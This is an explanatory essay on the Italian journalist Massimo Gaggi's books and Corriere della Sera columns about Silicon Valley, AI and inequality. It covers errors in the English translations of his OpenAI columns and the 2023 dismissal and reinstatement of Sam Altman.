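# Massimo Gaggi's writing on Silicon Valley, artificial intelligence and its risks

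## Who Massimo Gaggi is and what he has written

Massimo Gaggi is an Italian journalist who writes for the Milan daily Corriere della Sera, mostly about the United States. He has covered American politics and the American economy for more than twenty years. A growing part of that work concerns Silicon Valley's technology companies and the artificial intelligence (AI) they build. He approaches AI mostly as a political reporter, asking who gains, who loses work, who holds power and who makes the rules.

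### Career

Gaggi has worked at Corriere as a columnist, deputy editor and, from 2004 to early 2025, United States correspondent, according to *Massimo Gaggi*, a short biography from Taobuk, the book festival in Taormina, Sicily. Taobuk's notice for one of his talks, *America on the Brink*, gives 2004 to 2024 as the years he lived in the country. He arrived in the year Facebook started and Google went public, and left a little over two years after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a household subject.

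Gaggi was already writing opinion alongside his reporting while he lived in the United States. *Massimo Gaggi*, a speaker's biography from the Council for the United States and Italy (Consiusa), dates from those years and calls him a columnist who followed the country's political and economic affairs from within it. Because he did both kinds of writing, readers have to work out whether a given article is reporting or commentary.

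Corriere, founded in 1876, is a general newspaper with a national readership and an old base among the professional and business classes of the north. Harvard's *Andrea Marinelli*, a profile of one of the paper's foreign editors, calls it "Italy's leading newspaper". Such profiles tend to be generous to the employer, but the paper is certainly large. A press-cutting agency's stamp on Gaggi's 2026 book review *Non si vede ma è ovunque* ("You can't see it but it is everywhere") lists a print run of 173,584 and a *diffusione* of 210,186. *Diffusione* is the Italian trade's count of copies that reach readers, including digital ones, so it can exceed the print run.

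Gaggi writes for people who follow the news closely and may know nothing about how a language model works, so he leaves the engineering out. Before he criticises a company, he tells them where it came from and who runs it.

### The books

Both biographies call his books numerous and name only some. Those they name, with the newest added, are these:

- *La fine del ceto medio* ("The End of the Middle Class"; Einaudi, 2006), with Edoardo Narduzzi, on the shrinking middle class and the rise of a "low-cost society".
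- *Homo premium* (Laterza, 2018), subtitled "how technology divides us", on technology and inequality.
- *Crack America* (Solferino, 2020), on the political, racial and economic fractures of the United States.
- *La scommessa Biden* ("The Biden Bet"; Laterza, 2022), on America under President Joe Biden.
- *Profeti, oligarchi e spie* ("Prophets, Oligarchs and Spies"; Feltrinelli), with Franco Bernabè, a manager who has run the oil company Eni and the telephone company Telecom Italia.
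- *America dentro* ("Inside America"; Laterza, 2026), with Tamara Jadrejcic, a work of reportage on a country that has lost trust in its institutions.

Consiusa gives the years of the first four. Its list of recent titles stops at 2022, before the book with Bernabè came out.

AI takes up a modest share of these books. The library record for Laterza's *Homo premium* (2018) lists its subjects as technological unemployment, labour supply and employment forecasting. One of the book's ten chapters is mainly about AI, and its heading mentions both marvels and dangers. The share is smaller in *America dentro*. The table of contents that Laterza set in March 2026 has 21 chapters, including ones on guns, megachurches, the health-care market and Appalachia. The twentieth chapter, thirteen pages long, is on AI and is titled "Intelligenza per l'umanità o tecnocesarismo?" ("Intelligence for humanity,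 or techno-Caesarism?"). An earlier chapter covers the disappointed hopes of digital revolt, from Wall Street to Cairo's Tahrir Square.

*Homo premium* went on sale on 15 March 2018, according to FIRSTonline's *Intelligenza artificiale e rivoluzione digitale in un libro di Massimo Gaggi*, more than four and a half years before ChatGPT was released. By then Gaggi was already writing about AI moving from factory work into the work of analysts, doctors and accountants.

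FIRSTonline, an Italian business news site, also listed Bernabè, the former Corriere editor Ferruccio de Bortoli and Carlo Calenda, then a government minister, as speakers at the launch in Rome. The book was for the people who run Italian companies, newspapers and ministries. Bernabè was thus part of the discussion years before he and Gaggi published together.

### Five terms

Gaggi's writing on technology leans on a small vocabulary, and newspapers seldom stop to define it.

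*Generative AI* is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code on request.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a system with abilities comparable to a human's across most tasks.

*Big Tech* means the largest American technology companies, such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Gaggi uses the phrase a little loosely. The 2026 review lists Palantir, a much smaller company that sells data-analysis software to governments and armies, with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

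*Self-regulation* (in Italian *autoregolamentazione*) covers the limits that a company sets on its own products, with no law behind them.

The *EU AI Act* is the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI, which imposes duties that grow with the risk of the use.

When Gaggi wrote about ChatGPT in early 2023, the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. General rules, such as those on privacy, already applied to AI companies, but for most of what a chatbot might do to public debate, the main safeguard was the company's own restraint. His judgments of self-regulation from that period therefore concern the system in place before the Act.

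### What a column can carry

Most of Gaggi's published writing on AI companies consists of short signed columns, which need to be read differently from news reports. A reporter sets out what happened and who says so, and is expected to give the company a chance to reply. A columnist picks a few facts, most of them already public, to support a judgement, and signs the column to show whose judgement it is.

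A good example is the column of 9 February 2023 on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The English version is Gaggi (2023), in *The 2 Faces of Artificial Intelligence*. In about 350 words of Italian, Gaggi covers the company's founding, its turn towards commerce, and two of its products and their rivals, then closes with a verdict on self-regulation. That leaves no room for detailed evidence. One important claim, about the chatbot's power to multiply conspiracy theories, rests on "gli esperti di disinformazione che l'hanno testato" (the disinformation experts who have tested it). He doesn't name the experts or describe the test, though a news editor would have asked for both.

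The column is strong evidence of what Gaggi thought and what he told Corriere's readers, but weak evidence about ChatGPT. The claim that the chatbot spreads conspiracy theories may still be true, but checking it requires reading the experts' own work.

The electronic edition of Gaggi's book *Homo premium* contains 340,446 characters, according to Laterza's record, making it roughly 150 times as long as the OpenAI column. It has a four-page bibliography and an index, so a reader can trace at least some of its claims. The book went to press in February 2018, so it could cover the first driverless cars and the public backlash against Facebook, but not the chatbots that came later.

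Book reviews are a third form, and the easiest to misread. Gaggi's 2026 review presents an essay by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and ethicist of technology who advised Pope Francis on AI. Benanti calls the new form of power *potere computazionale*, or computational power. Gaggi uses the phrase in his opening paragraph as plain description, without quotation marks, and quotes Benanti only further down. He probably agrees with the idea, but it is Benanti's, and Gaggi would not necessarily defend every passage he summarises.

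### Where to find the texts

Corriere keeps much of its archive behind a paywall, so readers without a subscription depend on copies elsewhere. The main sources are Watching America, a volunteer-run site that translates foreign articles about the United States into English; Astrid, an Italian think tank that works on public institutions and reprints newspaper articles on its website; and publishers, who post reviews of their own books.

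Watching America, Astrid and the publisher Laterza each have their own reasons for choosing which articles to copy, and their choices affect the picture of Gaggi that an outsider gets. Watching America wants articles about America, so it would not pick up a column on, say, Italian schools and chatbots. Astrid's readers care about law and government. Laterza has every reason to post praise for its books. It published Benanti's essay and put Gaggi's warm review of it online, and it is also Gaggi's own publisher, with *America dentro* in its list that same spring. The review may simply be Gaggi's honest opinion of a writer he calls one of the sharpest in the field, but a reader should know about the connection. These three sources are not a fair sample of two decades of journalism, and it would be rash to infer from them how often he wrote about AI, or that he never addressed some topic.

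### How far to trust the English

The translations are a further difficulty. The OpenAI column can be checked unusually directly, because Watching America printed the Italian beneath the English. The two versions differ in several places, and one of the differences is serious.

Gaggi's column opens with what the founders of OpenAI wanted in 2015. In the Italian, they meant to steer research towards "obiettivi di utilità sociale anziché di massimizzazione del profitto" (goals of social benefit instead of maximum profit). The English translation reverses the meaning by omitting *anziché* ("instead of"), so that the founders pursue aims that would "both benefit society and maximize profits". The column tells the story of a company that began by renouncing profit and then changed, so with this error Gaggi's comparison with Google's loss of innocence makes no sense. A few lines later, the translation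 also drops "niente scopi di lucro" (no profit motive), a phrase that would have alerted an attentive reader to the mistake.

The English translation also changes the column's AI vocabulary. Gaggi quotes OpenAI as committed to "allineare la tecnologia agli interessi dell'umanità" (aligning the technology with the interests of humanity). The translator replaced this with OpenAI's well-known English sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, probably because translators often look for the original wording of a quotation. But the Italian column never mentions AGI. Someone working from the English could wrongly cite it as proof that Gaggi was discussing human-level AI with Italian readers in February 2023, and would miss that he had used the verb "align", which AI researchers use for the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend.

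Gaggi writes that OpenAI at first offered ChatGPT to the world "senza limiti" (without limits), which the English version mistranslates as "for free". He uses the same two words again for rival companies that released image generators with no restrictions, after Altman had placed some on OpenAI's own. The repetition links ChatGPT to the behaviour of those less careful rivals. The English sentence is still true, since ChatGPT was free, but it loses that link.

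Smaller slips shift the tone or the facts:

| Gaggi's Italian | Literal sense | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| *buonismo* (of Google's old slogan) | do-goodism, said with some mockery | "decency" |
| *Entrò Microsoft mentre...* | Microsoft came in while a commercial company arose beside the foundation | "Enter Microsoft, where..." |
| *i codici elaborati* | the code it had developed | "elaborate code" |

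The Microsoft line is the most likely to mislead, because "where" suggests that the new commercial company arose inside Microsoft, when it was actually OpenAI's own.

The translation accurately conveys Gaggi's closing judgement that self-regulation "non basta" ("is not enough"). A translation of this sort is good enough to show roughly where he stands, but readers need the Italian for finer points, such as what he thinks a company intended or whether he used a technical term.

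Even the Italian text is of limited use as a record of what OpenAI said. Gaggi puts in quotation marks a rule that barred licensed users of OpenAI's software from using it for inquiries into people's access to credit, jobs or other essential services, but he cites no document or date. The translator searched for the original wording without success and says so in a note to the English version.

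## The books: technology, inequality and American decline

*Homo premium* is Gaggi's fullest account of how digital technology affects society. When the book launched in March 2018, FIRSTonline summarised its thesis as the claim that the digital revolution creates a privileged elite and "dramatically impoverished masses". Robots had replaced manual workers, and AI was now reaching people who do intellectual work or deal with customers. The launch notice lists analysts, doctors, accountants, travel agents, journalists and lawyers. A new period of inequality would probably follow, with pockets of poverty among people who had lost their jobs or were in precarious, badly paid ones.

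Gaggi called his introduction "La profezia di Vonnegut" (Vonnegut's prophecy). Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), describes an America in which machines do nearly all the work, a small class of managers and engineers runs them, and everyone else has food, a house and nothing useful to do. The introduction closes with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 expected people a century later to work about fifteen hours a week and live well. Both writers thought machines would take over most labour, but they disagreed about whether people would be happy with the result. A later heading suggests that Gaggi doubted Keynes's optimism. It describes *pronipoti* (great-grandchildren) with less work and more comfort thanks to robots, but ends "ma è solo un cartoon" (but it's only a cartoon). *I pronipoti* is the Italian title of *The Jetsons*, the American cartoon about a family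 with a robot maid.

### From the counterculture to monopoly

The first chapter, "Silicon Valley, end of the fairy tale", covers Facebook's "horrible year", the regrets of the Twitter co-founder Evan Williams and the return of trade unions. The second follows the companies from "children of the Beat generation" to "new monopolists". Gaggi had told much of this story in Corriere a few months earlier. In *The 2 Cracks in the American Dream*, Gaggi (2017) described Silicon Valley and Hollywood as two dream factories that were losing their reputations in the same autumn, Hollywood over the abuse allegations against the producer Harvey Weinstein and Silicon Valley over Russian interference in the American elections. He thought the technology companies mattered more, because films sell dreams while the digital economy affects daily life and how states are organised.

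Gaggi writes that the Big Tech companies grew out of the Californian counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s and gradually became purely capitalist. He calls this legitimate and understandable, given how markets work, but objects to how long everyone took to notice. The public and politicians kept believing that the firms were making the world a better place even as they became giants and sometimes monopolies, which made it impossible to introduce limits and rules. The mood changed only in 2017. Gaggi's reasons include the threat to whole categories of jobs, "anche cognitivi" (cognitive ones too), the loss of privacy, and sexual and ethnic discrimination inside the companies, but he gives most weight to the Russian affair. He writes that Congress, which Big Tech's engineers had dismissed as obsolete, was finally starting to pay attention.

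This explains American inaction fairly well, but it is less convincing for Europe, where the same companies were about as popular. The European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, four months before the column, so the companies' popularity evidently didn't make rules impossible. The column also leaves out other likely causes of the American delay, such as lobbying.

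Gaggi writes in the column that the companies' *libertaria* inspiration gave way to a *liberista* one, meaning that a belief in personal freedom gave way to a belief in free markets. The English translation loses this meaning by using "liberalism", which most American readers would take as a move to the left. The same contrast appears in a heading in the ninth chapter of *Homo premium*, "La Silicon Valley dalla controcultura libertaria al liberismo".

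The book's headings are more cautious about remedies than the column's talk of rules. One of them, "Viva il monopolio, la competizione è roba da perdenti" (long live monopoly, competition is for losers), echoes a 2014 essay by the investor Peter Thiel, who argued that only firms free of competition can plan for the long term. Another is about whether the monopolies should be demolished, and its answer is that it would be better to dismantle their "cultura della prevaricazione", their habit of abusing their power. A law can split or fine a company, but changing its culture depends much more on the people who run it, and by 2023 Gaggi was writing that self-regulation isn't enough.

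### The end of work?

The third chapter, on AI, begins with the benefits. Its headings cover machines that help the elderly even before the young, personalised therapies, precision farming and a computer that detects cancer. They also cover a "conservative" algorithm, a program that has learned to bluff, and the use of algorithms in justice and war. A final heading is about how Big Tech also hires humanities graduates.

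The fourth chapter, "Fine del lavoro?" (The end of work?), presents two well-known, opposing views. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's Chinese business before becoming an investor, would leave work that requires creativity and empathy to people and the rest to machines. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, believes the century of great inventions is over.

Lee and Gordon disagree most clearly about productivity. If machines were taking over work as fast as Lee expected, output per hour should rise steeply, because fewer people could produce the same goods. Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), pointed out that it hadn't. Electricity, running water and the combustion engine transformed life between 1870 and 1970, while computers brought only a short burst of faster growth around the turn of the century. Inequality could grow under either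 view. In Lee's future the owners of the machines may collect most of the gains, and in Gordon's there is little growth and much of it goes to the top. The gap between elite and mass in *Homo premium* therefore doesn't depend on Lee being right, but the forecast of lost professional jobs largely depends on it.

As FIRSTonline reported it, that forecast had no date or number, which makes it hard to refute. The evidence on professional work is mixed so far. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations to official records of pay and hours. The occupations included accountants, journalists and legal professionals, all on the launch notice's list. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the eleven, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.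 But the surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used American payroll data that ran into 2025 and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. If that pattern lasts, the first people to lose out are those who never get hired, a group the launch notice doesn't mention.

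The two studies differ in the same way on service work. Customer support was among the eleven occupations in the Danish study, while in the American study employment fell among young customer service workers. Some people at the start of their careers may already be worse off, but neither study shows an impoverished mass.

Gaggi's next two chapters are about the jobs that might replace the old ones. He calls the sharing economy both innovative and crooked, and says Uber went from model company to "scandal factory". In one heading he describes the work of the future as very similar to today's volunteering. The "atlas of new jobs" includes data scientists, app developers and "garbage designers", along with philosophers and storytellers. In another heading he says that empathy can save your job, which is close to Lee's view. But care work takes a lot of empathy and often pays badly, so a job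 that machines can't do may still leave someone on the poor side of Gaggi's divide.

### The premium human

The seventh chapter, "Homo Deus o Homo premium?", takes half its title from *Homo Deus*, in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines technology giving some people almost godlike powers. Gaggi's alternative, *Homo premium*, is a customer who pays more for a better version of a service. His examples include food, genomics and the "invisible border" of 96th Street, where Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side meets much poorer East Harlem. The chapter ends with information "at two speeds", as privacy and cybersecurity become luxuries.

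A later case shows how privacy can become a luxury. Free social networks make money by using people's data to sell advertising. In November 2023 Meta began offering Europeans ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram for €9.99 a month on the web. Users who didn't pay had to accept targeted advertising based on their data or leave. A well-paid professional can easily afford the fee, but several subscriptions are a significant expense for a family living on one low wage. The 2018 heading was right about where the market was going in this case.

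In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million, finding that this choice breached the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms. Security has also become cheaper in some respects. In 2016 WhatsApp gave about a billion people free end-to-end encryption, which means only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Whether protection becomes a luxury seems to depend at least as much on the business model and the regulator as on the technology.

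In *Silicon Valley's Invisibles*, Gaggi (2017) had already described a starker version of the divide. Cooks, waiters and other full-time workers lived in cars or worn-out campers between Mountain View and San Jose, a short drive from the companies' offices, and joined gyms so that they could shower. They earned $12 to $19 an hour, or roughly $2,080 to $3,290 a month before tax at forty hours a week. A two-bedroom flat for less than $3,000 was almost impossible to find, while a battered camper cost $700. His main example is a woman known as Pinky, a model Facebook employee who volunteered in her free time and slept in her car.

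Her story came from a Fox report, and Gaggi gives no source for his estimate of "tens of thousands" of such workers. The arithmetic is persuasive, but the column supports the book's picture of a divided society better than the book's explanation of that division, because the gap it shows between rich and poor has little to do with automation. Machines hadn't replaced these workers, who had jobs partly because technology companies' staff ate in expensive restaurants. The same boom helped push rents beyond the workers' reach. Local limits on building also kept housing scarce, which Gaggi doesn't mention.

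It also quotes Ankur Jain, who chaired an association of young entrepreneurs called the Kairos Society and had criticised the technology industry for neglecting its social purpose. In the English version, Jain says that the industry is forgetting "the people that need solutions most". In Gaggi's Italian, also in quotation marks, Jain complains of expensive, trendy products that are light years from the interests of the *ceto medio*, the middle class. The English looks like Jain's original statement, in which case Gaggi reworded it to fit a subject he had been writing about since *La fine del ceto medio* in 2006.

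### Guaranteed income and government by data

Gaggi's ninth chapter, jokingly titled "Stop technology: I want to get off (with a guaranteed wage)", covers universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The heading on basic income ends in a question mark. Such a payment could replace some of a lost salary, but it would do less for someone who had also lost a profession, which is roughly the problem in Vonnegut's America. In another heading, Gaggi describes politics as having no answers to technology.

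The last chapter covers the shift from democracy to "datacrazia", politics in the age of algorithms, and young people for whom democracy has become optional. It also covers the dream of a digital public square built on blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers so that no single company controls it. In the final heading, Gaggi asks whether Mark Zuckerberg might become "a premium president". Zuckerberg never ran, although the technology chiefs later drew close to Donald Trump.

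### Big Tech's part in American decline

Technology plays a much smaller part in *Crack America*, published in 2020 during the pandemic. The publisher's description presents Trump as more the consequence than the cause of America's failure to reform its "rusty" capitalism. The symptoms are mostly older than Silicon Valley's power. Tens of millions of people lack health cover, life expectancy is falling, railways and the electricity grid have hardly advanced in almost a century, and graduates carry mortgage-sized debts.

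*America oggi*, a July 2020 review in the Monza weekly Il Cittadino, quotes a passage from the book that does mention technology. Gaggi believes that America still has the reserves to restart liberal capitalism, provided it can free itself from a degeneration into monopolies and oligopolies, "anche tecnologici" (technological ones included). He therefore treats the big technology firms as part of a wider failure of competition. This is a reformer's complaint, since it assumes that capitalism would work better with more competition.

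Gaggi's view of work had also changed. In 2018 he warned of both unemployment and bad jobs. By 2020, according to the publisher's description, statistics showed plentiful work but concealed insecurity and rapidly growing inequality. This is closer to the situation of the cooks and waiters in the 2017 column than to that of accountants displaced by software.

Gaggi also had an institutional explanation for the companies' power. When Willis Sparks interviewed him for *US election seen from Italy* before the 2020 vote, he said that the United States is used to giving companies "a lot of responsibility" in politically important areas. He was talking about the pandemic and did not mean this as criticism. American firms in Italy, including technology companies, had given hospitals a great deal, but Italians hardly noticed because the help came as private donations. If he is right, part of Big Tech's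 public role comes from an American habit that predates the internet.

According to its subtitle, *Profeti, oligarchi e spie* is about democracy and society in the age of digital capitalism. Gaggi wrote it with Franco Bernabè, who as head of Telecom Italia ran the kind of network on which the American platforms depend. Bernabè's experience is valuable but not disinterested, because telephone companies have long complained that they pay for these networks while the platforms make the profits. Because the book is co-written, it is weaker evidence of Gaggi's own opinions than *Homo premium*.

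### What the length of a book reveals

Most of Gaggi's columns take up one event or company, so his books better show how important he thinks a subject is compared with others. *Homo premium* gives nineteen pages to its chapter on AI and nineteen to the one on blockchain, which also covers Chinese AI and Italy's prospects. In early 2018, then, Gaggi saw AI as one of several technologies that might remake society, and he did not foresee how much more important than the others it would become. By 2026 he gave AI more weight. In *America dentro*, which Taobuk describes as a journey from Alaska to Appalachia, the AI chapter is longer than any of the nineteen before it, according to Laterza's contents list.

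*Homo premium* also has room for people who disagree, with a section each for Lee and Gordon. In a 350-word column, Gaggi would probably have had to choose one of them. He ends the chapter by arguing that the "fourth industrial revolution" won't be enough and that work itself needs rethinking.

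## The columns on OpenAI and on warnings of catastrophe

Gaggi's three openly available columns on OpenAI run from February 2023 to May 2024. He distrusted company promises from the start, but his view of Sam Altman changed. He first portrayed Altman as a philanthropist with good intentions and, by the last column, as another Mark Zuckerberg.

### A careful company and its rivals

Gaggi opens the column of 9 February 2023 in a room at the Rosewood Hotel in Silicon Valley, where a group of entrepreneurs that at first included Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a philanthropic foundation. Philanthropy couldn't pay for complex research, and giving the code away limited what the company could become. Microsoft invested, and a commercial company developed alongside the foundation. Gaggi writes that Altman still showed "sensibilità etica" (ethical sensibility), citing Dall-E 2 as an example.

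Dall-E 2, which OpenAI launched in 2022, makes images from written descriptions. Altman restricted it to prevent abuses such as disinformation and pornography. Less scrupulous start-ups then released similar software without limits, and many artists preferred it because it gave them more freedom. According to Gaggi, Altman launched ChatGPT to regain the lead, and it brought problems of its own. Gaggi concludes that self-regulation is not enough even when a company pursues it sincerely, as he then believed Altman did.

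The Dall-E 2 story is the best argument in the column because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. A company that restrains itself loses customers, and the harm it hoped to prevent happens anyway with someone else's software. Gaggi names no rival, but Stable Diffusion fits his description. Its makers released the model for download in August 2022, so people could run it on their own computers and switch off the safety filter. A law would at least have applied to every company at once, though it could hardly have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

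Gaggi's explanation of ChatGPT, that Altman wanted to win back artists who wanted fewer restrictions on pictures, is weaker. He gives no evidence for this motive, and a chatbot that writes text was unlikely to win those artists back.

### Three utopias

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, resigned in protest. On 20 November Microsoft, the largest investor, offered both men jobs, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave too. By the night of 21 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were losing their seats.

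Gaggi (2023) gave Corriere's readers his explanation two days later in *AI, Misplaced Genius and the 3rd Utopia*. He writes that digital technologies have brought great progress but were carried forward by three utopias that did a lot of damage.

Gaggi's first utopia is internet democracy. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and campaigner for online freedom, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which denied that governments had any authority in cyberspace. Gaggi illustrates the disappointment that followed by quoting the Twitter co-founder Evan Williams, who had thought that letting everybody speak freely would automatically make the world better. The second utopia is the belief that Google, Facebook and others only had to spread search engines and social networks to make us better human beings. Those companies moved from the common good to maximum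 profit, and Altman made OpenAI a nonprofit to protect it from the same temptation. The third is Altman's promise to develop AI for all humanity "senza regole esterne" (without outside rules), on the grounds that OpenAI had no shareholders and no profits. The English version uses "unsupervised", which loses the point about rules.

Gaggi uses the Italian verb *bastare*, "to be enough", in both this column and the earlier one. He writes that Williams thought more freedom would be enough, and that Google and Facebook thought the same of their products. In the February column, he writes that philanthropy had not been enough to pay for research, nor self-regulation to prevent harm. In both columns, the mistake he describes is treating something good in itself, such as free speech or a charitable owner, as a substitute for rules.

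The history does not fit this scheme neatly. Gaggi places Williams's regret "a few years" after Barlow's manifesto, but Williams expressed it in 2017, twenty-one years later. Williams was also talking about what had happened on a social network, so his words fit the belief in Google and Facebook at least as well as the belief in internet democracy.

A more serious problem is that Altman never promised to work without outside rules. In May 2023 he had asked the United States Senate to license the most powerful AI models. Rullo (2024), in *(Open)Ai saga*, a University of Naples study of the company, lists him among the supporters of an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gaggi's phrase fairly describes the conditions in which OpenAI mostly worked, but not what Altman promised.

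### Did effective altruism bring Altman down?

Gaggi writes in the November column that Altman's wish to move quickly towards human-level AI (AGI) and involve Microsoft more had prevailed over the pessimism of the *congiurati* (conspirators). He says they had expressed their fear of unethical AI through the "rigidità ideologiche" (ideological rigidities) of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Some of its members prioritise preventing an AI catastrophe.

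Some evidence supports this reading. Rullo reports that the director Tasha McCauley belonged to Effective Ventures, an effective altruist organisation, and that another director, Helen Toner, had worked for Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, which fund and evaluate charities and have roots in the same movement. Toner had also co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI's safety efforts and praised those of its competitor Anthropic. The board chose Emmett Shear to replace Altman. Shear counted himself among the "doomers", people who expect advanced AI to end badly. De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, found that some employees saw Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of the mission.

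But the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so Toner and McCauley needed the support of both other members. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had a reputation for sympathy with effective altruism, a looser connection than having worked for one of its organisations. Rullo mentions no connection for Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the question-and-answer site Quora and the one "conspirator" who kept his seat. Fear of catastrophe doesn't cleanly separate the two sides either. In May 2023, Altman had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rullo also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which over 60% of American adults thought the rapid growth of AI could put humanity's future at risk.

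On 20 November, three days before Gaggi's column appeared, the self-described doomer Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Later accounts mostly support Shear. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI released only the summary, which is a reason for some caution, but the people who dismissed Altman also talked mainly about honesty. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the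 memo's material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

So effective altruism helps to explain who was on the board and why some directors took oversight so seriously, but it doesn't explain the dismissal well. Directors with no interest in philosophy would also object to a chief executive who they believed had misled them. If rigid idealists caused the chaos, a more practical board might have made the nonprofit work. But the structure was the problem if a board with full legal powers couldn't remove a chief executive it had stopped trusting, and in that case Gaggi's conclusion about OpenAI is stronger than the reason he gave for it.

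### "Senza azionisti"

Gaggi's description of OpenAI as a company "senza azionisti" (without shareholders) matches its founding promise. Rullo quotes an early statement that a nonprofit could create value for everyone rather than for shareholders. But in March 2019 OpenAI created a commercial arm and limited investors' returns to a hundred times what they put in, a generous limit given that the Financial Times considered ten times an extraordinary success. By November 2023, when Gaggi's column appeared, Microsoft had invested $13 billion and held almost half of the commercial arm. Gaggi had described that arm in February, but someone who read only the November column could easily think that OpenAI had no owners expecting a profit.

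The omission affects his diagnosis, because he blames the chaos on "governance filantropica" (philanthropic governance). On paper, the philanthropic side was in charge. Investors could neither appoint nor dismiss directors, while the board could overrule or remove the chief executive. But the board couldn't control the staff, whose knowledge was OpenAI's main asset, and California doesn't let employers stop people from joining a competitor. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could therefore offer to hire them all and get most of what made OpenAI valuable without paying its other shareholders.

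Rullo also quotes the political scientist Mauro Calise, who had called OpenAI a "utopia" in the Naples daily Il Mattino three days before Gaggi used the word. Calise meant the attempt to reconcile the public good with the enormous profits that ChatGPT promised. His version fits the events better than Gaggi's, because the OpenAI that broke down was a hybrid, no longer the pure nonprofit of 2015.

OpenAI has since moved further from its founding promise. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and dropped the limit on returns. Microsoft received about 27% of the company and the nonprofit about 26%, but the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control, but gave up that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware,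 who supervise charities. Existing charity law therefore provided some outside constraint on OpenAI, and it had more effect than Gaggi's column suggests.

Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of working to maximise Microsoft's profits instead of serving humanity. A jury in Oakland rejected his case in May 2026 because he had brought it too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Il Foglio, an Italian daily, called this a "bureaucratic" victory for Altman and a push towards a stock-market listing.

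### From philanthropist to Zuckerberg

By the following spring, Gaggi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Runs outside the Rules*, no longer believed that Altman was sincere. Scarlett Johansson had twice refused to lend OpenAI her voice, and the company then launched a digital assistant that sounded very like her. OpenAI replied that it had hired a different actress before Altman approached Johansson. Gaggi thinks Altman undermined this defence by posting the single word "Her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays the voice of an AI.

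He connects the episode with the way AI companies collect training material. The New York Times had found that OpenAI transcribed a million hours of YouTube videos. Google, which owns YouTube, protested while using the same technique for its own AI. Gaggi expects the practice to hurt the companies eventually, because good material will be increasingly hard to find if they ruin the people who produce it.

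Gaggi mainly accuses Altman of greatly reducing or abandoning the precautions he had promised after he survived the "failed coup" by the board's "ala etica" (ethical wing). Sutskever had left. So had other scientists, and the company had told them to sign lifelong promises of silence or lose most of the equity they had earned. OpenAI had also dismantled its Superalignment team of twenty scientists ten months after creating it. This is much better evidence than the unnamed experts of February 2023, because readers can check the events. It doesn't quite show that OpenAI had abandoned its precautions, since the company said it was moving the team's work into other research groups.

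OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling future systems much more intelligent than people. Gaggi describes the team's job as guaranteeing the safety of the technologies OpenAI offered to the public, so his readers learned that the company had disbanded a safety team, but not that the team worked on the danger of losing control of AI.

At the end of the column, Gaggi accepts that people like Altman have more power than the leaders of many countries, but he asks readers to stop regarding them as statesmen. Two days later, Toner and McCauley drew on their experience on OpenAI's board to argue in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Gaggi had reached the same conclusion in February 2023.

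Watching America's translators could not find a source for one quotation in each of these three columns. The quotations are the licensing rule in February, "di proprietà dei cittadini del mondo" (owned by the citizens of the world) in November, and "Che ti piaccia o no, accadrà" (like it or not, it will happen) in May 2024. The English version attributes the last to Altman by adding "he said", but in the Italian it follows a mention of Silicon Valley's dominant culture, so it may be Gaggi's own summary of an attitude. Gaggi paraphrases loosely even when a statement has a known source. When the silence agreements became public, Altman said, "I did not know this was happening and I should have", which Gaggi rendered as "Non sapevo nulla, faccio correggere" (I knew nothing, I'll have it corrected). The untraceable quotations are probably paraphrases too, so they are not reliable as Altman's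 words.

### Who will be in control?

None of Gaggi's openly available columns is about Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google and warned of AI's dangers, about the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, or about the doomers as a group. His views on catastrophe have to be drawn from remarks he made while writing about other subjects.

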